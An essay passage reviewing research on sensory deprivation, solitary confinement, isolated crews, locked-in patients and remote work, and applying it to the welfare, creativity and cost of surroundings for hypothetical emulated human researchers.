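The US Army paid for a much larger experiment, which also tested how much expectation could explain. Myers, Murphy and colleagues (*Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, 1966) randomly chose 176 of 401 soldiers who had volunteered to spend 96 hours alone in dark, soundproof cubicles. Each cubicle was about seven feet by nine and had a foam bed, a chemical toilet and a refrigerator stocked with a liquid diet. The men could leave whenever they asked. Another 176 volunteers lived almost normally on the base.

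Sixty-five of the isolated men (37%) left early, mostly because of boredom and restlessness. Ten left on the first day (6% of those still inside), 17 on the second (10%), 24 on the third (16%) and 14 on the fourth (11%).

The isolated men rated their own stress as milder than these figures might suggest. Their ratings averaged about 50 on a scale where 48 stood for "indifferent" and 57 for "timid". The men living on the base averaged about 24, close to "steady". But only half of the isolated men said they would volunteer again, compared with seven in eight of the others.

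Myers and colleagues then put another 120 soldiers in the cubicles for half an hour and asked them to predict what four days would be like. These soldiers predicted the low mood quite well but did badly on specific experiences such as dreams, hunger and loss of contact with reality. They judged the level correctly in only 5 of 23 areas. Expectation may therefore have worsened the low mood, but it doesn't easily explain the specific experiences.

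### What later experiments left standing

Other laboratories could not reproduce some of the most dramatic McGill results. When the students there came out of isolation, they saw walls bending towards them and people changing size. Zubek, who ran many of the later experiments at the University of Manitoba, reports that nobody else found such severe distortions, even after 14 days, and that nobody had explained the difference.

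The rate of hallucinations depends heavily on what counts as one. In one experiment that Zubek describes, 71 people spent three days in sensory deprivation. When asked, 74% said they had seen lights, patches, patterns or objects. Only 23% had seen images they couldn't control, and 2% had seen any that also seemed real, at least at first. Myers and colleagues found that men who had been in the dark briefly reported images as often, and as vividly, as men who had been there for days. For an emulated researcher, odd lights in the darkness around her text would probably be more a nuisance than a sign of damage.

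The findings on thinking held up better, but the effects varied with the kind of restriction. After seven days of constant, featureless light and steady noise, people did worse at arithmetic, word-finding, spatial visualisation and abstract reasoning. On the same tests, seven days of darkness and silence affected only the memory and recognition of nonsense syllables. For text-only surroundings, darkness and silence are therefore a better background than featureless light and steady noise.

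Darkness and silence did impair some kinds of thinking, however. In one study, people made up a story about a picture before and after a day of sensory deprivation. Their second stories were at least a third shorter, while those of a control group stayed the same length. Zubek reports a possible explanation from the psychologist Peter Suedfeld, that people do as well or even better on tasks with a fixed answer and a familiar method, but considerably worse on open-ended ones. The Army results fit this fairly well. The isolated soldiers did better than the others at immediate memory and at noticing occasional tones, but worse at thinking of words and at counting down from a hundred by sevens.

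This is a problem for anyone who wants researchers to work in a dark room. Checking the steps of a proof has a fixed answer, but thinking of a promising lemma is much more like making up a story. An operator who tested copies only on puzzles with known solutions could conclude that they were fine and miss their loss of inventiveness.

The copies' own complaints might not help much either. Among the 34 isolated soldiers who took all five mental tests, those who reported the most trouble concentrating tended to do best at finding words and at the subtraction task. Myers and colleagues suggest that these men may have been trying harder, and so noticed the difficulty more.

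Isolation also seems to make people easier to persuade. McGill students who heard arguments for the existence of ghosts and clairvoyance came to believe in them more, and the change lasted at least two weeks. In other experiments, isolated people who heard pro-Turkish propaganda came to view Turks more favourably, and the less intelligent participants changed their views most. An emulated researcher would presumably be highly intelligent and so harder to persuade, but these results are the closest the experiments came to measuring drift. In text-only surroundings, nearly everything she perceives would come from whoever writes to her.

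### What softened the effects

Zubek had volunteers do physical exercises during seven days of constant light and noise. They had almost none of the usual problems with thinking and coordination, and their brain rhythms slowed less than half as much as without exercise, but about a third of them still gave up. In another experiment, giving people something meaningful to attend to reduced the problems with thinking.

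Contact with other people may help too. Soviet researchers isolated people one at a time for 15 days. When the isolation was total, the subjects' output of 17-ketosteroids, breakdown products of adrenal and sex hormones, went up. It did not change in experiments where subjects could communicate with the staff. Zubek thinks this might explain why Canadian experimenters, who talked a little with their subjects, had found no increase in stress hormones among those who completed their stay.

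These findings support giving an emulated researcher a text channel that somebody answers. None of the people in the cubicles had a library or regular letters from colleagues, but she could have both. She would then have plenty to think about, even with little to see, hear or touch.

### How soon the effects begin

Monotony and sensory deprivation can cause strange experiences within minutes. Mind Hacks' *hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes an experiment in which people reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after a quarter of an hour. The effects were strongest in those already prone to hallucinations. Lloyd and colleagues had 31 students listen to white noise for half an hour while wearing goggles made from ping-pong ball halves. The students reported aeroplanes, running water, voices and, in a few cases, a train.

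These very short experiments are also the most open to Orne and Scheibe's criticism. Mind Hacks points out that the 15-minute one used a panic button. Lloyd and colleagues told their students in advance that other people had heard sounds in the noise. Zubek paid little attention to experiments shorter than a day, partly because he doubted that sensory restriction had caused their results.

After four hours in the dark, the soldiers who would later leave early thought almost eight hours had passed, while those who stayed to the end thought it had been about five. Memory for meaningful material improved for the first 24 hours of sensory deprivation and then began to decline. A Japanese researcher found that people told shorter stories after a day of deprivation, but an 18-hour study found no significant drop.

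What happens after the second day is less clear. Some researchers thought the effects peaked around then and eased as people adapted. However, the soldiers who stayed in their cubicles grew more restless during each of the four days.

Across many experiments, about a third of volunteers left early whether the planned stay was 2, 4, 7 or 14 days. If distress simply accumulated, far more people should have abandoned the longest stays, so the similar rates suggest that people adapt, or at least that harm doesn't mount steadily. But people who volunteer for two weeks may be hardier than people who volunteer for two days, and everyone paces themselves against the end they expect, which an emulated researcher with no end date couldn't do.

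### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement usually spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell. They have more to see and hear than the volunteers in cubicles, but they can't leave, and they may stay for months.

In 2010, O'Keefe and colleagues published the study that divides the field. They followed roughly 250 male prisoners in Colorado for a year, comparing men in long-term segregation with men in the general prison population, and found no general decline among the segregated men. In *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020) point out that both groups had waited for their hearings in disciplinary segregation, a serious flaw because the comparison group had also just experienced isolation. The segregated men waited an average of three months for their transfer to the long-term unit.

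Morgan and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2016. According to Luigi and colleagues, they found a small to moderate worsening of mental health, with a significant effect on mood but none on psychotic symptoms or hostility. Luigi and colleagues pooled five studies with 4,517 prisoners and found that those who had been in solitary confinement had worse symptoms overall, by 0.45 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prisoner in that group had worse symptoms than about two thirds of the others. Luigi and colleagues also found significant differences in psychotic symptoms (0.35) and hostility (0.38).

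The Colorado study accounts for much of the disagreement. It supplied 48% to 67% of the effect sizes for psychological symptoms in the earlier analysis. Luigi and colleagues gave it the same weight as any other study and used only its first three months, when the comparison group had returned to ordinary prison life. The three-month limit avoids part of the flaw, but it discards most of a rare year-long record, including the later months, which would be the most useful for detecting slow harm.

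Neither analysis can fully separate the effects of isolation from the reasons prisoners were isolated. Prison staff are more likely to isolate people who already have a mental illness. Luigi and colleagues reply that the difference grew to 0.51 when they left out a study that included only mentally ill prisoners. This is somewhat reassuring, but prisoners without a diagnosis may also have been in distress before they were isolated.

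Two studies that adjusted for age and mental health history found that the risk of self-harm was 1.56 and 6.89 times as high among isolated prisoners. A study of 229,274 people, which adjusted for many other differences, found that those who had been in solitary confinement were 78% more likely to die by suicide in the year after release.

Isolation may harm some prisoners by keeping them from recovering. A Danish study followed prisoners for up to three months and found that those in isolation stayed depressed and anxious while the others improved. A Canadian study, however, found that isolated prisoners improved over two months. An operator who compared an emulated researcher only with her own earlier scores could miss a failure to recover, because her scores wouldn't fall.

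Lack of control probably contributes a good deal to the harm. Luigi and colleagues cite a study suggesting that hostile staff may trouble prisoners as much as isolation itself. Knowing how long the isolation will last doesn't seem to protect people much. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* reviews five studies of disciplinary isolation, which has a fixed length, and finds that its effects appear no milder than those of other kinds. Too few studies recorded the length of stay for Luigi and colleagues to work out how harm grows with it, so an operator can't learn from prison research how many weeks would be too many.

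### Crews who chose to be shut in

People generally fare better when they choose their confinement and have company. Basner and colleagues studied six men who spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow, ending in 2011. Two of the men showed no behavioural problems or psychological distress throughout. Two others accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported, and one of them developed lasting insomnia and often performed poorly on a test of alertness. The remaining two began sleeping and waking in altered patterns within the first few months.

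These men had real work, films, exercise, meals together and messages from home, and the organisers had selected them carefully. Two of the six were unaffected and one became less alert, but six people are too few for those proportions to mean much. A crew of one would also have had nobody to quarrel with or to help.

Stahn and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of nine people before and after 14 months at a German research station in Antarctica. Compared with a control group, they lost about 7% of the volume of the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in forming new memories. Those who lost more tended to do worse on tests of spatial thinking and attention. Monotony is a plausible cause, but they also lived through months of darkness in a small, unchanging group, with little chance to leave in winter. Nine people are too few to separate the effects of these conditions.

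NASA's CHAPEA missions, in which four people live for 378 days in a simulated Mars habitat in Houston, should add to this evidence. The first crew finished in July 2024, and NASA planned for the second to finish at the end of October 2026. Even very good results from both missions would be better evidence about the game-quality office with colleagues than about text-only surroundings.

### Which ingredients an emulated researcher would share

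| Setting | Sensation | Company | Control | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGill cubicles | Very poor | Very little | Could leave | No warning of hallucinations |
| Lit room with alarm button | Ordinary | None for four hours | Could leave | Strong expectation of harm |
| Army cubicles | Very poor | None | Could leave | Some worry beforehand |
| Solitary confinement | Drab | Very little | Almost none | Often fear or resentment |
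| Mars simulation | Limited but varied | Five colleagues | Volunteers with a strict routine | A hard but worthwhile job |
| Antarctic winter | Limited outdoors, varied indoors | A small group | Hard to leave | A hard but worthwhile job |
| Text-only surroundings | Very poor, with little sense of the body | Correspondents in writing | Whatever the operator allows | Whatever the operator has led her to expect |

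An emulated researcher could be worst off in how much control she has. The soldiers only had to ask and somebody came, but she could leave only if the operator had built an exit and somewhere for it to lead. If she were a spur, leaving might mean that the operator ended her, and a distressed person could hardly choose that freely. An operator could do much better at little cost, for example by giving her a command that replaced the darkness with a garden.

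Operators can also influence what emulated researchers expect, but only within the limits of honesty. A reassuring briefing would be fair before a three-hour run, because evidence supports it, but before a two-year run it would claim more than anyone knows.

The effect of company is harder to judge. The hormone results suggest that even slight contact with staff makes a difference, and letters from friends provide much more contact than that. The experiences of people who are almost completely paralysed and people who work in headsets are better evidence than those of prisoners for how far written or virtual contact can replace company in person.

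### Hours, weeks and years

The evidence is mostly reassuring for runs of a few hours. People may feel uneasy, see odd lights and misjudge the time, but they still think clearly. In one Japanese experiment, all 23 men completed 18 hours of restriction. These findings support restarting short-lived copies from a rested state, as long as the person chosen tolerates the first minutes. The fact that 6% of soldiers left on the first day doesn't mean that 6% of copies would, since copies of one person would tend to react alike.

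In runs lasting days or weeks, roughly one person in three would probably want to stop. Those who continue may do original work badly even if they do routine work well, and they may believe too much of what they read. Exercise, meaningful material and regular replies from other people would probably reduce these problems. Experiments with severe sensory restriction rarely lasted more than two weeks, so the evidence is reasonably direct only for the shorter runs.

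No study has kept people in surroundings as restricted as the cubicles for years. Prisoners have been isolated that long, but in drab cells rather than darkness, and they also faced hostility and coercion. The Mars and Antarctic crews had chosen to go, and had colleagues and varied surroundings. An operator planning two years in text-only surroundings would combine the severe restriction of the cubicles with the length of a prison sentence.

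### Everyone kept a body

All these people had working bodies throughout. The McGill students still felt the mattress, their breathing and their hunger, and they got up for meals. Zubek points out that even the strictest methods leave some touch, along with the sounds of breath and heartbeat. Immersion in warm water comes closest to removing the feeling of a body, and nobody could stand it for more than about eight hours. Wearing a mask under water is unpleasant for other reasons too, so this figure may exaggerate the effect of losing bodily sensations. But it doesn't support the idea that people would miss those sensations less than they miss sights and sounds.

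Some of the harm, though, came from the body. The soldiers complained of sore backs, headaches and tension, lost an average of 4.5 pounds, and were clumsy for some hours afterwards. An operator could spare an emulated researcher the sore back and the weight loss. The brain shrinkage found in the Antarctic crew might not appear either, unless the brain model included the slow growth and loss of tissue.

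The benefit of exercise is the hardest result to transfer to emulations. It might come from the sensations of movement, better blood flow, hormones, or just having something to do. An emulated researcher who jogs round a virtual park might get all of the benefit or none, depending on which of these the operator's body model leaves out.

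## How people think and work through narrow channels

The volunteers in the cubicles had almost nothing to do, whereas an emulated researcher would have a problem to solve and colleagues to write to. In that respect she would be more like people who live or work with a reduced connection to the world. Some paralysed people communicate only by moving their eyes, some office workers have spent a whole week in a headset, and many scientists work with colleagues in distant cities. All of these people perceive more than text, but each group lacks something an emulated researcher might also lack.

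### Awake and almost wholly paralysed

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. People with the classic form can't speak or move their limbs, so they spell out messages by blinking or looking up and down. In *Locked‐in syndrome* (2024), Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues list consciousness, thinking and hearing among the abilities that remain. Patients also still feel their bodies. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain. The syndrome therefore restricts what people can express far more than what they perceive, which makes it a better guide to communicating through a text channel than to living in text-only surroundings.

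Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Each patient rated their present well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, the best period before their stroke. Of the 65 patients in the analysis, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or above, which the researchers counted as happy. The typical rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

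These figures leave out 77 patients who never replied and 26 whose answers were incomplete. Those 26 had less education and more pain than the patients in the analysis. The 47 happy patients were 28% of everyone invited. If all 103 missing patients had been happy, the share would have been 89%. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases made the result look better than it should. For example, patients needed a helper to fill in the form, and some may not have wanted to sound miserable in front of someone they depended on.

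About 55% of the patients had recovered some speech and 70% some limb movement. Those who had recovered speech were more likely to be happy.

Even with these problems, the survey shows that some people live contentedly under restrictions that most healthy people would dread. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* and found that patients' quality of life was better than relatives and caregivers tend to assume.

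Contentment can also last. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 67 patients in 2007 and 39 of them again in 2013. Nearly 75% of the 39 reported a stable or better quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. Nobody knows how the other 28 would have answered. Bruno and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their finding that patients who had been locked in for longer were happier, which could be because unhappy patients die sooner as well as because people adapt.

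Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients may be those who managed to change their needs and values, while the unhappy ones couldn't let go of the values of their earlier life. If patients do adapt this way, it is plainly good for them, but a similar change in an emulated researcher could be drift that goes unnoticed because the researcher seems increasingly content. The survey doesn't show whether such changes affect moral judgement.

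### Full-time work through a brain implant

Only 21% of the patients in Bruno's survey spent most of the day on activities they considered important. A recent case from California gives better evidence about work. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a 45-year-old man with paralysis and severely slurred speech from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. UC Davis Health (2026) names him as Casey Harrell.

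Surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of a man's brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software converts the activity there into likely speech sounds and then into words on a screen. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute.

The system still made many mistakes. Harrell rated 53% of the sentences as exactly right at the first attempt, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. One of these was a request for access to "the premium waters for the anna doll". Nonsense like this is easy to notice, but a wrong lemma number in an otherwise sensible sentence would not be. The software also favours likely sequences of words, so it would probably have more trouble with a term that a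 mathematician had just invented. An operator converting an emulated researcher's motor signals directly into letters could read far more of her brain than 256 electrodes can, but would still have to watch for the same problems.

In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell calls the speech decoder "only half of the puzzle", because he also needed to control a mouse to work independently. After the researchers added mouse control, he used it for about two hours a day. An emulated researcher at a terminal might also need a way to point, scroll and arrange documents, which would take almost no computation.

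Harrell's case shows that a skilled adult can keep a demanding routine for nearly two years when most of his words pass through a narrow channel. But he is one person, and Card and colleagues did not assess the quality of his work. He also perceives the world around him, and he spoke with family and friends in person, joined video calls and browsed the internet. His case leaves open whether he could have kept his job if he had perceived only text.

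### A working week in a headset

Office workers in virtual reality, by contrast, can speak and move normally, but software replaces what they see. In the study by Biener and colleagues, 16 university employees or researchers did their own work for one week in a headset and one week at a desk. Half began with the headset week.

Average workload on a standard questionnaire rose 35%, from 34 to 46. Frustration rose 42%, from 2.45 to 3.49 on a seven-point scale. By the paper's averages, anxiety more than doubled, from 2.42 at the desk to 5.3 in the headset, but its summary gives a rise of only 19%. The summary also overstates the fall in usability, giving 36% when the averages show 26%.

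To make the two weeks comparable, the researchers gave people a low-resolution screen, a touchpad instead of a mouse, and a slow remote connection at the physical desk as well as in the virtual office. The study therefore probably understates the gap between this virtual office and a comfortable physical one.

Many of the complaints were about equipment that an emulated researcher would never wear. The next table sorts the main ones from the interviews.

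| Complaint about the headset week | People who mentioned it, of 16 | Would an emulated researcher share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort, mostly from weight and pressure on the face | 11 | No |
| Tiredness | 7 (2 at the desk) | Perhaps, since the long and unfamiliar working day seemed to be the main cause |
| Poor tracking of the keyboard | 4 | Only if the operator's software had similar faults |
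| Typing movements mistaken for commands | 3 | Only if the operator's software had similar faults |
| Unease at not seeing who was nearby | 3 | Yes, if people could observe her without her knowledge |
| No paper to write on | 2 | Only if the operator supplied none |

Two more people, not counted among the 16, dropped out on the first day, and their reasons need the same sorting. One had regular migraines, and the headset's weight triggered one. The other couldn't sit in a relaxed position because of the weight, missed their usual equipment, and felt anxious, sick and disoriented after about two hours. A badly matched body model could also disorient an emulated researcher.

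Nine people liked the isolation because it helped them concentrate, while three found it a bit scary that they couldn't see others in the real room. An operator could ease part of this fear by telling an emulated researcher when somebody is watching.

Some discomfort eased with practice. Eye strain fell significantly faster over the week in the headset than at the desk, and many other scores seemed to improve within a day or two, although those trends weren't statistically reliable. *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild* (2025) reports interviews with people who had regularly used a headset for professional work for at least six months. Some people can therefore keep working this way, but the interviews can't show how many, because anyone who hated the headset would have stopped before six months.

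*Hold Tight* (2024), a video analysis of the week-long study, shows participants holding the headset in place, taking it off, eating, using their phones and talking to other people, so they were not really shut in. Biener and colleagues found that breaks averaged about ten minutes in the headset week and seven at the desk.

The study is weak evidence about the quality of anyone's work, because people rated their own productivity and the only direct test of performance was typing, which was 8% slower in the headset. Biener and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 27 people spent eight hours in a virtual office and a physical one, took an alertness test six times a day, and had more lapses of attention in the virtual office. That suggests people may check things slightly less carefully there, but these participants wore headsets too, so the office itself may not have caused the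 lapses.

### Ideas over a video call

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested originality in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022). They paired more than 600 volunteers, either in one room or over Zoom, and gave each pair five minutes to think of creative uses for a Frisbee or bubble wrap, then a minute to choose their best idea. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports that the Zoom pairs had 20% fewer ideas, though that figure may be somewhat high.

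A field experiment at a telecommunications company gave a similar result. According to Nature Asia, 1,490 employees at five sites were randomly paired to invent products. Pairs who met in person came up with more ideas, and more creative ones, than pairs on video, but the video pairs were no worse at choosing which idea to pursue. The researchers had to drop a Polish site because employees there met in a hotel and were too distracted by the coffee and cookies, Medical Xpress (2022) reports.

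The reason for the difference matters more to an operator than its size. Brucks and Levav found that people on video calls kept their eyes on the screen, and Stetka reports in *Scientific American* that people who looked around the room more also had more ideas. The proposed explanation is that narrowing what people look at also narrows what they think of. Brucks therefore advises turning off the camera while thinking of ideas, so that people can walk about.

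If she is right, emulated researchers' surroundings matter more than the channel they communicate through. A researcher who exchanged letters from a virtual house with a garden could look out of the window while she thought, but in text-only surroundings she would have only the words to look at.

Horvát and Uzzi (2022), in *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation*, instead attribute the effect to a limit on how much information teammates can share through a screen. That limit would also apply to a text channel, and a garden wouldn't remove it. An operator could distinguish between the two explanations by giving two groups of copies the same text channel, housing one group in a rich house and the other in a bare room, and comparing their ideas.

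Brucks told CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, that the effect probably won't weaken as people get used to the software, because it also appeared among engineers who worked together. But her experiments lasted minutes, and an emulated researcher would have months to find better habits.

### Writing instead of talking

Some findings on written discussion are the opposite of those on video. *Getting with the times*, a review of group decisions in virtual settings, reports that groups produce more ideas by chat and email than in conversation. People who are talking have to take turns and may forget their ideas while they wait, whereas in writing everyone can contribute at once.

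The same review reports that virtual teams usually make worse decisions than teams that meet in person. One reason it gives is that their members tend to treat information that challenges their views much like irrelevant information. The report of worse decisions conflicts with the finding that pairs working over video chose product ideas just as well as pairs in one room. This may be because choosing a product idea in a pair is easier than settling a disagreement in a larger group.

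An emulated alignment team that worked entirely in writing might therefore have plenty of proposals but choose badly among them. This would be a serious failure if the team were deciding whether an AI system was safe to use, since the most valuable message might be the one that contradicted what everybody believed. The team could reduce the risk by having a separate group of copies read only the objections.

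Remote work may also help people think by giving them more freedom. *The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* argues that people who can decide when and where to work are more likely to experiment and keep working on uncertain problems. An emulated researcher would get this benefit only if the operator let her choose her hours and surroundings.

If she needed to meet people, a shared virtual room might supply some of what writing leaves out. In *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction*, people's sense of being together was strongest in person and weakest on video. Virtual reality came in between, but was not significantly better than video.

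### Breakthroughs and distance

Short experiments with Frisbees are a long way from research. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, studied 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents by comparing teams in one city with teams spread over several. They scored each work by what later authors cited:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only the references. If ten later works split into these groups as five, three and two, the score is (5 − 3) / 10 = 0.2. A high score means later authors treated the paper as a new starting point. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

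The share of papers with a score above zero fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents it fell from 67% to 55%. After Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size, individual authors and other factors, the shares were much closer, at 20.4% and 19.5% for papers and 58.2% and 56.5% for patents. Part of this narrowing may be due to a different comparison, because the adjusted figures compare one-city teams with all others, including teams in neighbouring cities.

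A relative loss of 3% to 4% is small, and the standard for a "breakthrough" is low enough that most patents meet it. Papers from distant teams also received more citations on average.

The change in who does what is larger. Lin and colleagues used published statements of each author's contribution to follow 21,373 scientists who had worked both in single-city teams and in teams spread across cities. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when the team was in one city and 51% when it was not. Their chance of performing experiments barely changed, from 42% to 43%. The researchers suggest that early ideas are hard to put into words, while later technical tasks are easier to describe and hand over.

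An alignment researcher may have a vague worry about a training method long before she can write down how it might fail. A colleague talking to her face to face might notice her hesitation and ask about it, but if they only exchange letters, she might never mention it. The people outside might gradually send her only well-defined jobs, such as checking a proof or debugging an experiment. Her output would look excellent, even though the outsiders would be choosing all the problems.

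The pattern might have other causes. People often join a distant team because it needs a particular technical skill, in which case the project determines both the distance and the role. Lin and colleagues also measured distance between cities, not how people communicated. A remote team might have held weekly calls and met twice a year, and a team in one city might have worked mostly by email. The figures therefore don't measure the effect of communicating by text. They also don't apply to emulated colleagues who share a virtual office and use text only to reach outsiders, since most of their early conversations would happen inside that office.

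### Contentment and sound judgement

None of these studies shows whether a contented person still reasons and judges well. In the survey of locked-in patients, only half of the happy respondents wanted doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and Bruno and colleagues concede that this makes the patients' statements of happiness harder to interpret. In the French pain survey, most of those in pain had not told the clinical staff. An operator who relied on an emulated researcher's messages could therefore miss suffering as well as poor judgement.

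People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to where they work best. Biener and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred natural virtual scenes but were more productive in an office-like one. One participant in their own study liked the isolation and said he did more work than usual in the headset, but nobody checked whether he did.

An operator could compare the originality of copies in rich and poor surroundings by asking outside experts to rank the copies' research proposals, but experts often disagree about unfamiliar ideas. Lin and colleagues could score a paper only after other people had cited it, so an operator using their method might not learn for years that a team had stopped having good ideas while still checking proofs without mistakes.

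## Whether cost pressure would push surroundings below a safe level

An operator who moves a researcher into a bare room saves money but may get less work from her. If the lost work is worth more than the saving, even a selfish operator has a reason to keep her in the better room.

### The break-even point

Let B be the hourly cost of running the brain and E the hourly cost of convincing surroundings. The researcher does p₁ units of useful work an hour with the surroundings and p₀ without them. Each unit of work costs (B + E)/p₁ in the first case and B/p₀ in the second. Stripping the surroundings away therefore pays only if:

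p₀ / p₁ > B / (B + E)

Put another way, the operator loses money if her output falls by more than E/(B + E).

At the estimated prices of $40,000 an hour for the brain and $30 for the surroundings, that limit is 30/40,030, or 0.075%, which is 27 seconds in a ten-hour working day. If the lack of a window distracts the researcher for half a minute a day, the operator loses more than the window would have cost. The limit is lower if she sleeps for eight hours, because the brain model runs for 24 hours a day and the room for only 16. The room then costs $480 a day and the brain $960,000, so 18 seconds of lost work would cancel the saving.

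Now suppose the brain costs only $30 an hour, the same as the surroundings. Stripping the surroundings pays unless her output falls by half or more. Even if she were too dejected to work for four hours out of every ten, the operator would still get more work per dollar than before.

| Brain, per hour | Surroundings, per hour | Loss of output that cancels the saving | Out of a ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
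| $40,000 | $30 | 0.075% | 27 seconds |
| $3,000 | $30 | 1% | 6 minutes |
| $300 | $30 | 9% | 55 minutes |
| $30 | $30 | 50% | 5 hours |

These figures assume that the work is worth only what it costs to produce, as in Hanson's very competitive economy, and that the operator can spend the savings on more researchers. If the work is worth more and the operator has only one researcher to run, lost time matters more. For a $30 brain whose work is worth $200 an hour, roughly what a senior professional earns, the limit drops from five hours to an hour and a half.

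An operator can apply the same test to each improvement separately. Replacing a $2 game-quality office with convincing surroundings costs another $28 an hour, which pays for itself if the researcher gains about 25 seconds of work a day. This calculation puts a dollar figure on Hanson's 0.1% remark.

The formula protects the researcher's output, but it protects her welfare only where making her unhappy would reduce that output. If a bare room makes her unhappy without slowing her down, the operator would choose it to save the $30. If it makes her faster, perhaps because she has nothing else to look at, the operator would choose it even if a garden were free.

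### A loss too small to measure

An operator might not be able to tell whether a researcher's loss of output was above or below the limit. Suppose a copy's daily output typically differs from its average by 10%. The operator would need about 280,000 working days from copies in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.075% difference by the usual statistical standard. At $40,000 an hour, that would cost more than $200 billion. For the cheap brain, the limit is a loss of half the output, which would be obvious within days, but stripping the surroundings would save money even with quite large losses.

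Even a modest experiment to test whether researchers need convincing surroundings would cost far more than the surroundings themselves. Running 20 copies in each of two settings for six months at human speed would cost about $7 billion. Convincing surroundings for one researcher over the same period would cost about $131,000, so the same money could pay for the surroundings of more than 50,000 researchers. An operator who cares only about the budget should buy the surroundings and skip the experiment. Finding out what happens to the researcher's values is a better reason to run it than saving money.

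Real managers may not reason this way, because the $30 appears on a bill, where someone with a savings target can see it, but nobody records the missing half-minute.

### Where the protection fails

The operator who causes the harm may not be the one who pays for it. Suppose a laboratory hires a copy of a mathematician for three months from the company that owns her saved state, and keeps her in a bare room. She works well throughout but goes back listless and takes a year to recover. None of this appears in the laboratory's accounts. If she were a spur, the damage might never appear, because the operator would end her first. Compute cost has little to do with this failure. The laboratory saved only about $66,000 on surroundings, against about $88 million for the brain, but it had no reason to spend even that much to prevent someone else's later loss. A contract could make it pay for any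 decline, as car hire contracts do for dents, but only for kinds of decline that somebody knew how to test for.

Poor measures of research can also lead an operator to choose worse surroundings. Suppose that in good surroundings a researcher checks 100 proofs a month and has five original ideas, while in a bare room she checks 102 proofs and has three. An operator who counts only proofs would conclude that the bare room had raised output by 2%. The cubicle experiments make this pattern plausible, since volunteers seemed to cope better with routine tasks than with open-ended ones. Drift would be even harder to count than original ideas. This operator would prefer the bare room even if both rooms were free, so compute cost isn't the cause here either.

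The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, expects employers to know their emulated workers' abilities very well. He suggests in Econlib (2016) that an employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and hold every other copy to the standard they reached. This might reveal how many proofs an emulated researcher can check in a day, but it would be a bad way to learn whether she still judged an AI system's plan as she would have before the scan, because a frightened copy has a strong reason to give the answer her employer wants.

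Distillation is the one case in which compute cost would push surroundings below a safe level. If a distilled emulation cost $30 an hour and its body and room cost another $30, removing them would halve the bill. The operator would save money as long as each researcher lost less than five hours of work a day as a result. If ten researchers shared an office, surroundings might cost $13.80 an hour per researcher, and that limit would fall to a little over three hours. The operator would still have a strong reason to accept a good deal of harm.

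A project can also run short of time for design even when it has enough computing power. If designing an office and a body model takes 10,000 hours, 20 designers would need about three months. The formula can account for design cost by including it in E, spread over all the hours that researchers use the design. A $2 million design used by one researcher for 1,000 hours adds $2,000 an hour, which raises the limit from 27 seconds a day to 29 minutes. If a thousand researchers each used the same design for 1,000 hours, it would add only $2 an hour for each of them, and the limit would be 29 seconds a day.

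So good surroundings make financial sense wherever the team is large. But a laboratory that believes a rival is two months ahead may start its researchers in whatever room it has and promise to improve it later. Cheaper graphics chips wouldn't help in this case, because the shortage is of skilled designers. A finished office that laboratories could license from one another would remove most of the excuse for poor surroundings.

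### Choosing people who don't mind

Operators could also raise p₀ by emulating different people. Employers in Hanson's scenario choose whom to copy, and Caplan asks in Econlib why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. In another Econlib post (2016), he adds that docile workers are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience.

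*Book Review*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, similarly observes that an emulation economy can ignore the moral horror of 99% of people by copying the 1% who are willing. A reader in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, thought that many such people already exist. Egoists who don't regard a copy as themselves might agree to be copied with few or no assurances about what would happen to the copy, who would have to live with the terms.

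While brains are expensive to run, compute cost gives operators little reason to select researchers who tolerate bare surroundings. Someone who works just as well in a bare room as in a good one saves the operator 0.075%, while someone who is 1% better at research is worth about 13 times that saving. Once the brain costs as little as the room, though, a tolerant researcher could do the same work for half the price, and few differences in talent among the best candidates would be large enough to outweigh that saving.

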